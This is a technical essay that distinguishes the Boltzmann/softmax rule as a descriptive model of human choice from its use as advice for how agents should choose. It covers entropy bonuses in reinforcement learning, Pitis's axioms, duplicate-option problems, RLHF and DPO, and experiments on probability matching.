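In their simulations, soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, all of which required precise actions. It did better on three other tasks, including one in which the agent had to find its way around a wall. The two algorithms differ in more than the entropy bonus, so this comparison doesn't isolate the bonus's effect. Better evidence is that soft actor-critic controlled the vehicle and the quadrotor better when it was modified to leave out the bonus wherever soft and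 ordinary values diverged strongly.

### Chance and choice

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, has an independence axiom, which implies that a lottery is worth the average of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. By this standard, a Boltzmann choice among options worth 2, 1 and 0 is worth 1.58, and an agent that values it at 2.41 is irrational.

Pitis replies that the axiom is sound for chance but need not apply to choice. The average is the right value when the environment imposes an outcome on the agent. But an agent that makes its own choice could still do something else. Pitis argues that this freedom can make a menu worth more than a lottery over the same options with the same probabilities, in which case the entropy bonus is the extra value. For example, an agent that is still learning can adapt its choice to its latest estimates, which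 it could not do if a lottery decided for it.

Pitis applies the independence axiom only to lotteries over fixed plans, in which all the randomness comes from the environment. A further axiom requires the agent to rank plans consistently over time. Together, these axioms imply that an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of what follows. Pitis assumes that this also holds when the agent itself will randomise later.

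These axioms leave open how the agent should choose from a menu and what the menu is worth. Pitis adds four conditions:

- Policy IIA: the relative odds of two options depend only on the difference between their values.
- Policy monotonicity: a better option always has a higher probability than a worse one.
- Value IIA: an option's probability depends only on how much the menu's value would fall without it.
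- Value monotonicity: improving an option never makes the menu worth less.

Pitis, unlike Luce, means these conditions as advice, which affects what could count against them. *Axiomatic Tests for the Boltzmann Distribution* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) gives testable axioms for the same formula. If observations violate those axioms, the formula does not describe the observations. But an agent that violates Pitis's conditions is supposed to change. Data cannot show that it should, so each condition needs an argument.

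Policy IIA is useful in practice because it lets engineers add or remove actions without changing the relative odds of the rest. Value monotonicity is also attractive, because an agent that violates it can value a menu less when it gains an option. A Boltzmann agent that values menus by average reward does this. It values a menu of options worth 2 and 1 at 1.73, and adding an option worth 0 lowers this to 1.58, because the agent will sometimes pick it. With the entropy bonus, adding the option raises the menu's value from 2.31 to 2.41.

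### The proof in three steps

The first step derives the choice probabilities. By policy IIA, the odds of one option over another are some function ψ of the difference in value. For any three options a, b and c, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c. If the two differences are d₁ and d₂, this means

ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

Policy monotonicity makes ψ an increasing function, and the only increasing functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials of the form exp(βd) with β > 0. The choice probabilities must therefore follow the Boltzmann rule. This part of the argument goes back to Luce.

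The next step derives the value of the menu. By value IIA and the monotonicity conditions, losing an option that has probability p always costs the same amount, f(p), whatever else is on the menu. Take a menu of two options worth q₁ and q₂, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Without option 2, the menu is worth q₁, so the full menu is worth q₁ + f(1 − p). Without option 1, it is worth q₂, so the full menu is also worth q₂ + f(p). Equating the two and using the Boltzmann probabilities gives

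f(p) − f(1 − p) = q₁ − q₂ = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)).

This equation alone has many solutions. A third option supplies another requirement, because a menu must have the same value whichever order its options are added in. Only one function meets both requirements:

f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p).

Value monotonicity rules out discontinuous solutions. Pitis also assumes that an option's contribution to the menu approaches zero as the option gets worse without limit.

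In the example, the best option alone is worth 2. When the agent adds the option worth 1, it picks that option with probability 0.269, so the menu's value rises by −log(1 − 0.269), or 0.31. Adding the worthless option, which the agent picks with probability 0.090, raises the value by another 0.09. The total is 2.41, as before. In general, the total is (log S)/β, which equals the average reward plus H/β. Pitis therefore derives the entropy bonus from the four conditions rather than assuming it.

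The last step substitutes this menu value into the sum of present reward and discounted future value that came from the axioms about chance. The result is the soft Bellman equation, whose logarithm comes from the four conditions.

### How far the argument goes

The proof is valid, but its conclusion is only as convincing as its four conditions, as Pitis acknowledges. Pitis uses one of them, policy monotonicity, to exclude maximising, and calls it a minimal condition of rationality. An agent that always takes the option worth 2 violates it, because the agent gives the options worth 1 and 0 the same probability, zero. Someone who favours maximising can reasonably ask why an agent should take the second-best option more often than the third-best when it need not take either. Maximising satisfies the weaker condition that a better option never has a lower probability than a worse one.

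The derivation of the entropy bonus depends mainly on value IIA, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. The argument for it appeals to coherence. Under policy IIA, removing an option with probability p always divides the remaining probabilities by 1 − p. Value IIA requires that the resulting loss of value also depend only on p.

Two example menus show how strong this condition is. One has two options worth 2. The other has one option worth 2 and ten worth −0.30. At β = 1, an option worth 2 is chosen with probability one half in either menu, so under value IIA, removing it must lower the menu's value by the same amount in both, which is 0.69. A maximising agent loses nothing when one of the two equal options is removed from the first menu, but loses 2.30 when the only good option is removed from the second. The ordinary average reward of a Boltzmann agent doesn't follow value IIA either. It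 stays at 2 in the first menu and falls by 1.15 in the second. A reader who thinks these losses differ has a reason to reject the condition. Pitis shows that two other assumptions could replace value IIA, but given the remaining conditions they are equivalent to it, so they offer no independent support.

The argument also assumes that having a choice is valuable, and Pitis acknowledges that the axioms do not explain why. Freedom to choose is useful to an agent that may learn something before it acts. But if the options are worth exactly 2, 1 and 0 and nothing more can be learned, the agent can obtain at most 2 by choosing, which is less than the 2.41 assigned to having the choice.

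The figure of 2.41 is right in ordinary reward if Gumbel disturbances with an average of zero change what each option is worth, and the agent sees them before choosing. If it then takes the best option, it earns 2.41 on average. But this agent maximises, and the Boltzmann rule only describes how its choices look to an observer who can't see the disturbances. Pitis suggests that errors in an agent's own value estimates might take roughly this form, and says that making the argument exact would require a justification of the noise model. Even then, an agent that acts on its errors wouldn't earn the extra 0.41, because the errors give it no useful information about what the options are worth.

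The axioms do not determine β. At β = 10, an agent takes the best of the three options 99.995% of the time and still satisfies all four conditions. The theorem therefore excludes exact maximising but allows policies arbitrarily close to it, and the result on average reward implies that closer policies earn at least as much as more random ones. Someone who wants an agent to be noticeably random needs a further argument for a low β.

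A low β can even leave the agent without a finite value to maximise. In an example from Pitis, a safe action has a reward of 10 and halves the weight of everything that follows, while a risky action has a reward of −25 and doubles that weight. Always playing safe is worth 20. Below β = 0.38, the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution, because a Boltzmann agent always takes the risky action with some probability. Pitis avoids this by adding an axiom that the far future eventually stops mattering whatever the agent does, which excludes problems like this one.

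The theorem also applies only when there are at least three options. With two, policy IIA requires only that the odds depend on the difference in value, and many formulas satisfy that. For a difference of one unit, the Boltzmann rule at β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time. A rule based on the normal distribution would pick it 84% of the time and also meet both conditions on the policy. Human raters who compare two chatbot answers have only two options, so IIA alone does not justify using the exponential there.

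### Red buses, blue buses and paraphrases

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the best-known objection to IIA in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In its popular form, a commuter likes driving and taking a red bus equally and does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus. Under the Boltzmann rule, the commuter now chooses each of the three options a third of the time, so driving falls from one half to one third even though the two buses differ only in colour.

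Together, k copies of an option have the same probability as a single option whose reward is log(k)/β higher. At β = 1, having ten copies of an option instead of one raises its total probability as much as adding 2.30 units of reward would. Pitis applies this to a language model that chooses among eleven answers of equal value, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Each answer has probability 1/11, so the paraphrases together get 91% and the distinct answer gets 9%. Raising β doesn't change these probabilities, because the answers are equally good.

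When the rule is used to predict people's choices, this objection is a factual claim about what people do. *LESS is More*, by Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), describes a test with 80 online participants, three of whom the researchers excluded for inattention. One group chose between a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right, and 47.5% went left. Another group had the same choice plus two more paths on the right, similar to the original right-hand path. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

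Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each path's exponential weight by a measure of how many paths are similar to it. This model predicted that 47.5% would still go left, which was not statistically significantly different from the observed 41%. The second group had only 37 people, so the result is stronger evidence against the Boltzmann prediction than for the replacement. Either way, a model that fits better would fix this problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that the Boltzmann model of people has a more serious problem, because no kind of noise can account for all the ways people fall short of the best choice.

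The problem with using the rule to prescribe what an agent does is that the agent's behaviour then depends on how someone happened to list its options. Two programmers could give an agent the same abilities and rewards, list the actions differently, and get different behaviour. This is a problem even though the agent in the example loses no reward, because all eleven answers are equally good. The fact that people behave differently is a weak objection to the rule as advice, since an agent need not imitate commuters.

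When the options differ in value, this also lowers the agent's average reward. If the ten paraphrases are each worth 1 and the distinct answer is worth 2, an agent with β = 1 picks a paraphrase 79% of the time and averages 1.21. With one paraphrase instead of ten, it would average 1.73, while a maximising agent would get 2 in both cases.

Duplicates also distort the value of the menu. At β = 1, eleven equally good answers give an entropy bonus of log 11, or 2.40, while two different answers would give log 2, or 0.69. If the bonus is the value of having a choice, as Pitis proposes, most of it here comes from choosing between answers that do not differ.

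Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, show how this can affect an agent in training. They trained a soft actor-critic agent that started in the bottom right corner of a four-room grid and earned a reward only at the top left. It could move in four directions, but its list of actions contained many copies of "right". As the number of copies grew, the agent stayed near its starting point and never reached the goal. Baram and colleagues then changed the bonus to reward variety in where the agent went next instead of variety in its actions. The new bonus treats actions that lead to the same place as one action, and the agent trained with it reached the goal.

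On standard simulated robots, the change helped when rewards were rare but made little difference when they were frequent. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from poor exploration, which matters less when frequent rewards guide the agent.

Pitis recommends the nested logit model, a remedy that McFadden developed for human choices. A designer sorts the options into groups, or nests, of similar options. The agent first picks a nest and then an option within it. Inside nest k, it follows the Boltzmann rule with inverse temperature βₖ, which gives the nest a soft value Vₖ. It picks nest k with probability proportional to exp(μ × Vₖ), where μ is a separate inverse temperature.

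In the example, the ten paraphrases form one nest and the distinct answer forms another. The odds of choosing the paraphrase nest are 10 to the power μ/βₖ, to 1. If μ equals βₖ, the paraphrases have a combined probability of 91%, as under the plain rule. This falls to 76% if μ is half of βₖ, and to 56% if μ is a tenth of βₖ. As μ/βₖ approaches zero, the two nests become equally likely.

To use this remedy, the designer must decide which options belong together and how strongly to group them. The rewards don't determine this, because a paraphrase and a different answer may have the same reward. The nested rule also satisfies IIA only within each nest, so Pitis's theorem no longer supports the policy as a whole. Pitis accepts this and concludes that designers should not use the plain Boltzmann rule when actions are related in ways that make IIA unsuitable.

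Continuous actions raise the same problem, since there is no list of options to count. Pitis notes that soft actor-critic measures entropy in whatever coordinates its programmers chose for the actions. If the same steering movements were described on a different scale, the entropy bonus would favour different ones.

Many developers replace the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is a trusted or starting distribution over actions. The agent picks an option with probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(β × reward). If eleven equally good answers consist of one distinct answer and ten paraphrases of another, the reference policy can give the distinct answer 50% and each paraphrase 5%. The agent keeps those probabilities because the rewards are equal, so the duplicates don't make the distinct answer less likely. The plain Boltzmann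 rule is the special case in which the reference policy gives every listed option the same probability. A designer who uses the plain rule has therefore chosen a reference policy, and IIA does not justify that choice when the list contains duplicates.

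## Why the two uses are easily confused

Researchers use the Boltzmann rule to predict people's choices, and engineers build agents that follow it, but both groups rely on many of the same theorems, names and programs. A writer can therefore switch from one use to the other without explaining why, and the equations will stay the same.

### One theorem about entropy

The Boltzmann rule gives the choice probabilities with the highest entropy for a given average reward. Jeon and colleagues use this theorem to model a person when they know only that person's average reward. Franke and Degen use it the same way, but in the next part of their tutorial they apply it to an agent deciding how to act.

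In one example, a decision-maker called Alex chooses among three options worth 0, 1 and 1, and averages 0.75. To get this average, Alex must take the worthless option exactly a quarter of the time, but can divide the remaining choices between the two good options in any way. Entropy is highest when Alex takes each good option 37.5% of the time, which gives the Boltzmann probabilities at β ≈ 0.41.

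A modeller who knows nothing else about Alex has no reason to predict that Alex favours one good option over the other, so an even split is the sensible guess. If Alex always takes the same one, the modeller can correct the guess.

Franke and Degen also apply the same theorem from Alex's own point of view, where its quantities mean something different. They suppose that the rewards may change, and suggest that Alex should choose as randomly as the desired average allows, because someone who keeps trying different options will notice a change sooner.

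| Quantity | A modeller predicts Alex | Alex follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of 0.75 | What the modeller knows or assumes about Alex | A target that Alex has set |
| Entropy | The modeller's uncertainty about what Alex will pick | How widely Alex spreads choices as a hedge |
| β of 0.41 | A measure of how far Alex falls short of the maximum | A result of the target |

The change in the first row matters most. The modeller has to accept the figure of 0.75, but Alex could aim for 1, and the theorem gives no reason for Alex to aim lower.

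Franke and Degen's clearest case is a target of 1, where Alex switches between the two equally good options. Hedging this way loses no reward, so a maximising agent can do it too. They then say that similar considerations apply to lower targets, and call the argument informal. A lower target has one advantage, which is that Alex sometimes tries the worthless option and can notice if it improves. At a target of 1, Alex never tries it. But a target of 0.75 gives up a quarter of a unit of reward per choice. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how often rewards change and how much Alex gains by noticing, and the theorem includes neither quantity.

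### Names that sound like praise

Laidlaw and Dragan describe "Boltzmann rationality" as the most common way to model people's random departures from optimal decisions. Here, "rationality" names a model of how people fall short of being rational. Pitis uses the same phrase for a policy that designers should adopt if they accept certain axioms, and lists models of human behaviour alongside methods for training agents as examples.

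The names for β are also inconsistent, and include "rationality parameter" and "optimality parameter". *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024), which proposes letting β vary with a person's situation, calls the usual fixed β a "suboptimality constant". Other papers call it a noise parameter, although choices become less noisy as it rises. "Rationality parameter" is probably the most misleading name for a machine's β, because a programmer can give a low β to a machine that knows exactly what every option is worth.

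*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) goes further and defines an "optimal agent" that chooses by the Boltzmann rule. This agent makes mistakes and expects to keep making them, because it values future situations by assuming that it will choose by the same noisy rule when it reaches them. As with any Boltzmann agent that values menus by average reward, adding a poor option to a menu can lower the value the agent gives it. That is reasonable for a person who knows they make mistakes, but odd for an agent described as optimal.

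The word "optimal" makes more sense in the context of the paper, which is about people. Evans and colleagues wanted a machine to infer what people like even when they have false beliefs or give in to temptation. They modeled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, under which someone may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Their "optimal" agent lacks these biases.

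In one of the paper's examples, someone makes three trips, two ending at a donut shop and one at a vegetarian café. A model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. Without temptation, the model infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise. The Boltzmann rule accounts for behavior that the named biases don't explain. A reader who saw the paper's definition of the "optimal agent" out of context could easily mistake it for advice on how to act.

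### One algorithm for robots and people

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) is a tutorial that treats choosing an action as inference from evidence. In it, the two uses overlap in substance as well as in wording. For a single choice at β = 1, the method works as follows.

1. Attach a yes-or-no variable, called optimality, to every action. The probability of "yes" is the exponential of the action's reward, after subtracting a constant so that no reward is above zero.
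2. Suppose that the agent picked an action uniformly at random and the answer was "yes".
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate which action the agent probably picked.

If three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, subtracting 2 from each reward and exponentiating gives "yes" probabilities of 1, 0.37 and 0.14. Dividing each by their sum gives the Boltzmann probabilities, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. For a sequence of actions, Levine assumes that the answer is "yes" at every step and works backwards from the end. If the environment is deterministic, this gives the soft Bellman equation.

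An engineer who knows the reward can calculate these probabilities and train a robot to act by them. A researcher with recordings of people knows the actions but not the reward. The researcher assumes that the answer was "yes" for every recorded action, guesses a reward and calculates the same probabilities. The researcher then adjusts the guess to make the recorded actions more probable and repeats the calculation. This method is called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and each round includes solving the engineer's problem.

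"Maximum entropy reinforcement learning", a common name for a way of training robots, comes from a way of modelling people. Levine takes the name from Ziebart and colleagues, who proposed maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008 to infer rewards and model human behaviour. Researchers have since used the inverse method to infer people's intentions so that robots and brain–computer interfaces can assist them.

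The same policy can mean different things in the two settings. Levine describes a four-legged robot whose reward depends on its speed but not its direction. Under the maximum-entropy method, the best policy is to run in all directions with equal probability, which is useful if engineers later want to train the robot for a narrower task. But a researcher who recorded people walking equally often in every direction and applied the inverse method would infer that they didn't care where they went.

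Treating choice as inference does not by itself give an agent a reason to act randomly. Step 1 assumes the exponential. Levine admits that this assumption may look arbitrary, and defends it on the grounds that it leads to a convenient result. The calculation then gives the probability that the agent picked each action, but sampling an action from those probabilities is a further decision. When the environment involves no chance, the most probable sequence of actions is the one with the highest total reward, so an agent could use the same model and choose that sequence.

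Exact inference leads to bad choices if the environment involves chance. Because it assumes that everything went well, it overestimates how often the agent will be lucky. Suppose one action always leads to a situation worth 1, while another leads to a situation worth 4 with probability 0.1 and to one worth −10 otherwise. The gamble is worth −8.6 on average, but exact inference assigns it the logarithm of the average exponential, which is log(0.1 × e⁴ + 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰), or 1.70. The agent would therefore choose the gamble 67% of the time.

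Levine fixes this by letting the inference change the agent's actions but not the environment's odds. This restores the ordinary average of −8.6, and the agent gambles less than once in 10,000 choices. Ziebart and colleagues made a corresponding change to the inverse method in 2010, and Levine notes that the resulting algorithm is identical.

However, the reasons for the change may differ. An agent that overrates its luck will do badly, so its designer should correct the error. Someone modelling people should correct it only if those people don't make the same error.

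### Raters and the model they train

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the exponential formula twice. Developers first collect raters' votes between pairs of answers and fit a reward to them with the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(reward of a − reward of b)))

Franke and Degen show that this is the Boltzmann rule for two options, here with β = 1. The developers then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. Pitis gives the ideal result:

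probability that the model gives answer a = reference probability of a × exp(β × reward of a) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all answers)

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts how people vote, and it is wrong if they vote differently. The formula for the trained model gives the probabilities of a chatbot's answers. It follows from the developers' choice to maximize the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Data on how people vote therefore can't show that this second formula is wrong, but the developers might have good reasons to choose a different goal.

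The two formulas also have separate inverse temperatures. Developers can infer only the product of the raters' β and the reward scale from votes, so they can set this β to 1, which is why it doesn't appear in the Bradley–Terry formula. They choose the trained model's β, and a larger value means a weaker penalty. Pitis points out that Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced the widely used training method direct preference optimization in 2023, use β for the strength of the penalty, so in their notation a larger β keeps the model closer to its reference policy.

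It is easy to mistake the trained model for a copy of its raters. Suppose there are only two answers, A and B, the reference policy gives each of them half the time, and 73% of raters prefer A. The fitted reward of A is then one unit higher than that of B. If the developers set β to 1, the trained model gives answer A 73% of the time, exactly the raters' share. At β = 5, it gives A 99.3% of the time. In general,

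the model's odds of A over B = the reference odds × (the raters' odds)^β.

The raters' mistakes can therefore affect the model's behaviour. If a more careless group of raters prefers A only 60% of the time, the fitted difference in reward falls to 0.41, and at β = 5 the model gives A 88% of the time. The answers have not changed, and the raters' carelessness is no reason to give the worse one more often. Developers who knew about this could compensate by raising β to about 12.3.

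Direct preference optimization combines the two formulas. It solves the formula for the trained model for the reward and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. In the notation used here, this gives

probability that a rater prefers a to b = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−D/β)),

where D is the logarithm of the model's odds of a over b, minus the logarithm of the reference odds. Developers then adjust the model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The left-hand side is a prediction about a rater and the right-hand side contains the chatbot's own answer probabilities, so one equation serves both uses. The equation still doesn't imply that the chatbot should answer as a rater votes. At β = 0.2, for example, with even reference odds, a chatbot that gives A 55% of the time corresponds to raters who prefer A 73% of the time.

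### A proposal to spread effort by softmax

Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit (2022) recommend the rule to a whole community in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. They object to "argmax prioritisation", in which the community ranks causes and puts massive resources into the top one.

Leech and Kulveit give several reasons for a community not to back only its top cause. Extra people and money do less good as a cause becomes crowded, and the top cause will not suit everyone. A community that backs only its current favourite also learns little about the alternatives. When two causes are nearly tied, small changes in the estimates can make people switch back and forth, which is very wasteful. Leech and Kulveit report cases in which people lost years this way.

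They propose dividing effort among causes by softmax instead. The community would start with a high temperature, which spreads effort widely, and lower it as it learns more. They give the example of a diner who goes to the best restaurant about 70% of the time, the second-best about 20% and the third-best about 5%.

For an explanation of softmax, Leech and Kulveit link to *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (2018), an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan. Its example is also a diner, Tom, who is choosing between a French restaurant worth 5.3 on average and an Italian one worth 3.2. A rational Tom always goes to the French restaurant, while a softmax Tom with β = 1 goes to the Italian one 11% of the time. The textbook uses softmax because people don't always choose rationally, and softmax is a simple model of sub-optimal choice from which a machine can infer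 their preferences. Tom's visits to the Italian restaurant are mistakes, whereas the diner in Leech and Kulveit's own example is exploring.

A reader who liked the proposal quoted the textbook's line about sub-optimal choice and worried that audiences would have to take on trust a method that began as a description of irrationality. The reader had tried to explain such ideas to people without a technical background, had found the usual justifications either too technical or unconvincing, and asked for the most convincing argument for the method.

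One respondent hoped for evidence that learning agents come to choose Boltzmann-rationally in many realistic environments, or for a theory of why they should. Another pointed to exponential weights, a method for choosing repeatedly against an adversary. Both respondents looked for the right kind of support, because neither relied on how people choose.

Another reader doubted that the proposal had a principled justification and wanted a proof that the rule was at least approximately optimal. One of the authors replied that "principled" meant only that the rule was not arbitrary and had a short derivation from something fundamental, such as entropy. That standard is too weak for advice, because the entropy theorem gives an equally short derivation for a modeller who only wants to predict Alex.

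The reasons in the post support spreading effort, but they don't single out softmax. Suppose 90 people can work on two causes, and x people on the first and y on the second do 2 log x + log y units of good. The best division is 60 and 30. If the total is 2√x + √y instead, the best division is 72 and 18. Applying softmax to the weights 2 and 1 at β = 1 gives about 66 and 24, which is best in neither case. Softmax would give the best division if the value of adding effort to a cause fell by the same amount, log(2)/β, every time that cause's share doubled, but nothing in the post suggests that real causes behave this way.

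In each case the best division does the most total good, and nobody has to choose at random. Dividing effort this way is consistent with the proof that a mixture never beats its best component, because that proof relies on each option being worth the same however much of the probability, or here the effort, goes to it.

Softmax does reduce switching between causes. If two causes are tied and one estimate rises by 0.1, softmax at β = 1 moves 2.5% of the total effort, while simple maximising moves everyone working on the other cause. But a maximiser who took into account what is lost by switching would usually avoid it too.

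Leech and Kulveit concede much of this in an appendix on "enlightened argmax". People who maximise could take into account personal fit, crowding and the shortage of mentors. Leech and Kulveit accept that with perfect coordination and all the relevant knowledge, maximising could deliver all the benefits claimed for softmax. They respond that people can't do this calculation well and rely on rankings from a few central organisations. They even accept that the whole post could be recast as a complaint that people maximise over single actions when they should maximise over ways of deciding.

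Seen this way, softmax is a rule of thumb for approximating a maximum that nobody can calculate. Recommending it is reasonable, and one can test the recommendation by comparing its results with those of other rules of thumb. The exact formula matters little to the proposal, since the paper says readers can mentally replace "softmax" with "smooth".

### Whose choices, and judged by what?

The textbook that Leech and Kulveit link to distinguishes the two uses clearly in a later chapter. Models of choice can help with solving practical decision problems or with learning what people want and believe. The textbook recommends a model of optimal choice for decision problems whenever the calculation is feasible, but for learning about people only if the model fits the data.

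This suggests two questions to ask of any passage that contains the formula: whose choices do the probabilities describe, and what would show that they are wrong? Sometimes the probabilities don't describe choices at all. Franke and Degen point out that image classifiers use softmax to turn scores into probabilities that a picture shows a dog, a cat or a goldfish. Those scores need not measure how good anything is, so a passage about this use is neither a prediction of anyone's choices nor advice about them.

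A writer can use the Boltzmann formula to predict or to recommend choices, whether the chooser is a person or a machine, so knowing who the chooser is does not settle which use is meant. "Tom goes to the Italian restaurant 11% of the time" is a description if a record of Tom's dinners could refute it, and advice if the objection to it would be that Tom could eat better.

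## Why success at predicting people does not make the rule good advice

The Boltzmann rule often predicts people's choices well, as it did for the votes on chatbot answers that Xing analysed. Someone might conclude that an artificial agent should choose the same way. In full, the argument is:

1. The Boltzmann rule predicts people's choices well.
2. If a rule predicts people's choices well, an agent should choose by it.
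3. Therefore, an agent should choose by the Boltzmann rule.

People who argue this way usually leave premise 2 unstated, and it is false as it stands. A good model of typing predicts that people will sometimes write "teh", but a word processor shouldn't write "teh" as often as they do. To repair the premise, someone would have to show that the noise in people's choices helps them and would also help the agent, or that the agent gains something by behaving as people do.

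### Forecasting an event and betting on it

Suppose a marble drawn from a bag is green 75% of the time and red otherwise. A forecaster should give green a probability of 75%, but someone betting on the colour should back green every time.

The two answers differ because the forecaster and the bettor have different goals. If the forecaster gives green a probability of q, the average penalty under cross-entropy is

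−0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.75. If the bettor backs green with probability q, the share of correct bets is

0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q,

which keeps rising until q = 1.

| Probability given to green | Forecaster's average penalty (lower is better) | Bettor's share of correct bets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 62.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 72.5% |
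| 1 | Infinite | 75% |

Researchers judge a Boltzmann model of a person as they would judge a forecaster. If a rater picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, the best model gives that answer a probability of 75%. But an agent that has to give one of the two answers should give the better one every time, just as someone betting on the rater's choice should always bet on that answer. A bettor who instead chose between the answers with the model's probabilities would win one-sixth fewer bets on average.

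### People who match probabilities

Many people bet as if they were forecasting, choosing each option about as often as it wins. Psychologists have studied this habit, called probability matching, since the mid-twentieth century. Vulkan (2000), in *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching*, surveyed experiments in which people choose repeatedly between two options, and found disagreement about what the term means and whether the data are valid.

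Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, ran a simple version with 120 students. The students learned that 40 random draws from a bag had produced 30 marbles of one colour and 10 of the other, say green and red. They then guessed the colours of 20 more draws and earned $0.50 for each correct guess. Matching those proportions in their guesses would earn $6.25 on average, while always guessing green would earn $7.50.

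The researchers excluded 18 students, mostly for incomplete or confused answers. Of the rest, 46 were strict matchers, whose share of green guesses equalled their own estimate of the share of green marbles. Only 14 students guessed green every time.

One defence of matching is that people are looking for patterns. Koehler and James cite an earlier experiment in which people who matched on a random sequence were more likely to notice a pattern in a later sequence that had one. To test this defence, Koehler and James told some students only the totals and asked them how many of the 20 guesses should be green, so these students could neither see a pattern nor use one. Matching was just as common among them. Besides, people who see each outcome whatever they guess can look for patterns while always guessing green.

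Afterwards, Koehler and James described both strategies to the students and asked which would earn more. Of the 46 strict matchers, 18 ranked maximising higher, while only one of the 14 maximisers ranked matching higher. A second study with hypothetical payments gave similar results. For many of them, matching seems to have been simply the first strategy that came to mind.

People also match less when they have more reason and opportunity to improve. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, gave participants large financial incentives, regular feedback and extensive training. All three helped, and large proportions of participants learned to maximise, though according to Koehler and James it took many hundreds of trials before most did so.

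Matching is therefore a real habit that a model of people should include. But it is poor evidence about how to choose, since many people who match prefer another strategy after enough thought or practice.

### From matching to an algorithm

Eysenbach and Levine nevertheless use matching to motivate maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. They begin with reports of matching in ants, bees, fish, ducks, pigeons and people. They argue that matching is not just a result of youth or ignorance, because older children and adults match more than young children. They also cite a comparison in which Yale students nearly always matched while rats almost always chose the better option, and conclude that more intelligent creatures are more likely to match.

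The evidence on intelligence is mixed. Koehler and James cite studies in which people with higher cognitive ability matched less. The rats also had the better strategy if the goal was to collect as many rewards as possible. The students' greater intelligence is a reason to ask why they matched, but it doesn't show that matching was the right choice.

These experiments also give little support to the exponential formula. In Koehler and James's task, guessing green was worth $0.25 more on average than guessing red. With β at 4.39 per dollar, the Boltzmann rule gives green a probability of 75%. Doubling the payment would raise that probability to 90% with the same β, but a person who matches probabilities would still guess green 75% of the time.

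Eysenbach and Levine use "probability matching" in a second sense when they apply the term to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The trained agent matches a distribution that its designer constructs by exponentiating rewards, whereas the students matched the frequencies of the colours. Eysenbach and Levine base their argument on theorems about agents that are uncertain about their reward, not on animals. Those theorems need separate treatment.

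*The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (Zombori, Urban and Olšák, 2021) also cites experiments on humans and animals, as one reason to use an entropy bonus when training a neural network to guide a program that searches for mathematical proofs. The best version of the system proved 17.4% more theorems on a standard test than the best previously published system of its kind. This result supports the bonus much better than those experiments do, although the new system differed from the old one in other ways. The network's probabilities only determined how the program divided its search among possible steps, and spreading a search widely can be sensible even when the only goal is to find a proof.

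*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) defends matching more directly. It shows that an agent will match if its goal is to minimise the divergence between two distributions, and argues that matching is therefore not purely irrational. But this doesn't explain why an agent should have that goal. The paper accepts that matching gets less reward in simple, unchanging tasks, but suggests that the extra exploration may make up for this in complex, changing ones. This is the right kind of reason because researchers can test it by comparing how much reward different agents get.

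### What the noise says about the best choice

People's randomness may be less foolish than probability matching makes it look. Whether an agent should copy it depends on its cause, and the usual explanations give no reason to copy it.

If a person who prefers tea sometimes picks coffee by mistake, then tea was the right choice under the model, and an agent that accepts the model should choose tea. If the person's tastes instead change from day to day in ways the observer can't see, the person chose the better drink every time, and an agent that follows this example should maximise too. If the probabilities only express what the modeller doesn't know, they don't describe how the person chooses.

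People might also randomise on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this by asking participants to choose between lotteries. They asked some questions three times in a row and told participants beforehand, but 71% still gave different answers to the same question at least once. Forgetfulness can hardly explain this, and their tastes are unlikely to have changed within seconds.

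Only one randomly selected round counted for payment, so participants who varied their answers could not collect prizes from both lotteries and were leaving the choice between them partly to chance. For some questions, participants could pay a small fee to have a simulated coin choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. In a questionnaire, most of those who varied their answers said they did so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. When the researchers repeated one question with stakes ten times as high, half of the participants still varied their answers.

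*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews many similar findings, including some outside the laboratory. A German university admissions system asked applicants to submit several rankings of universities at once, although only one would count. In one study of its records, 14% of applicants submitted inconsistent rankings even when they had no strategic reason to.

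This is good evidence that some people want to randomise, but they may be wrong to want it. Agranov and Ortoleva note that someone who maximises expected utility should never strictly prefer a mixture, let alone pay a fee for one.

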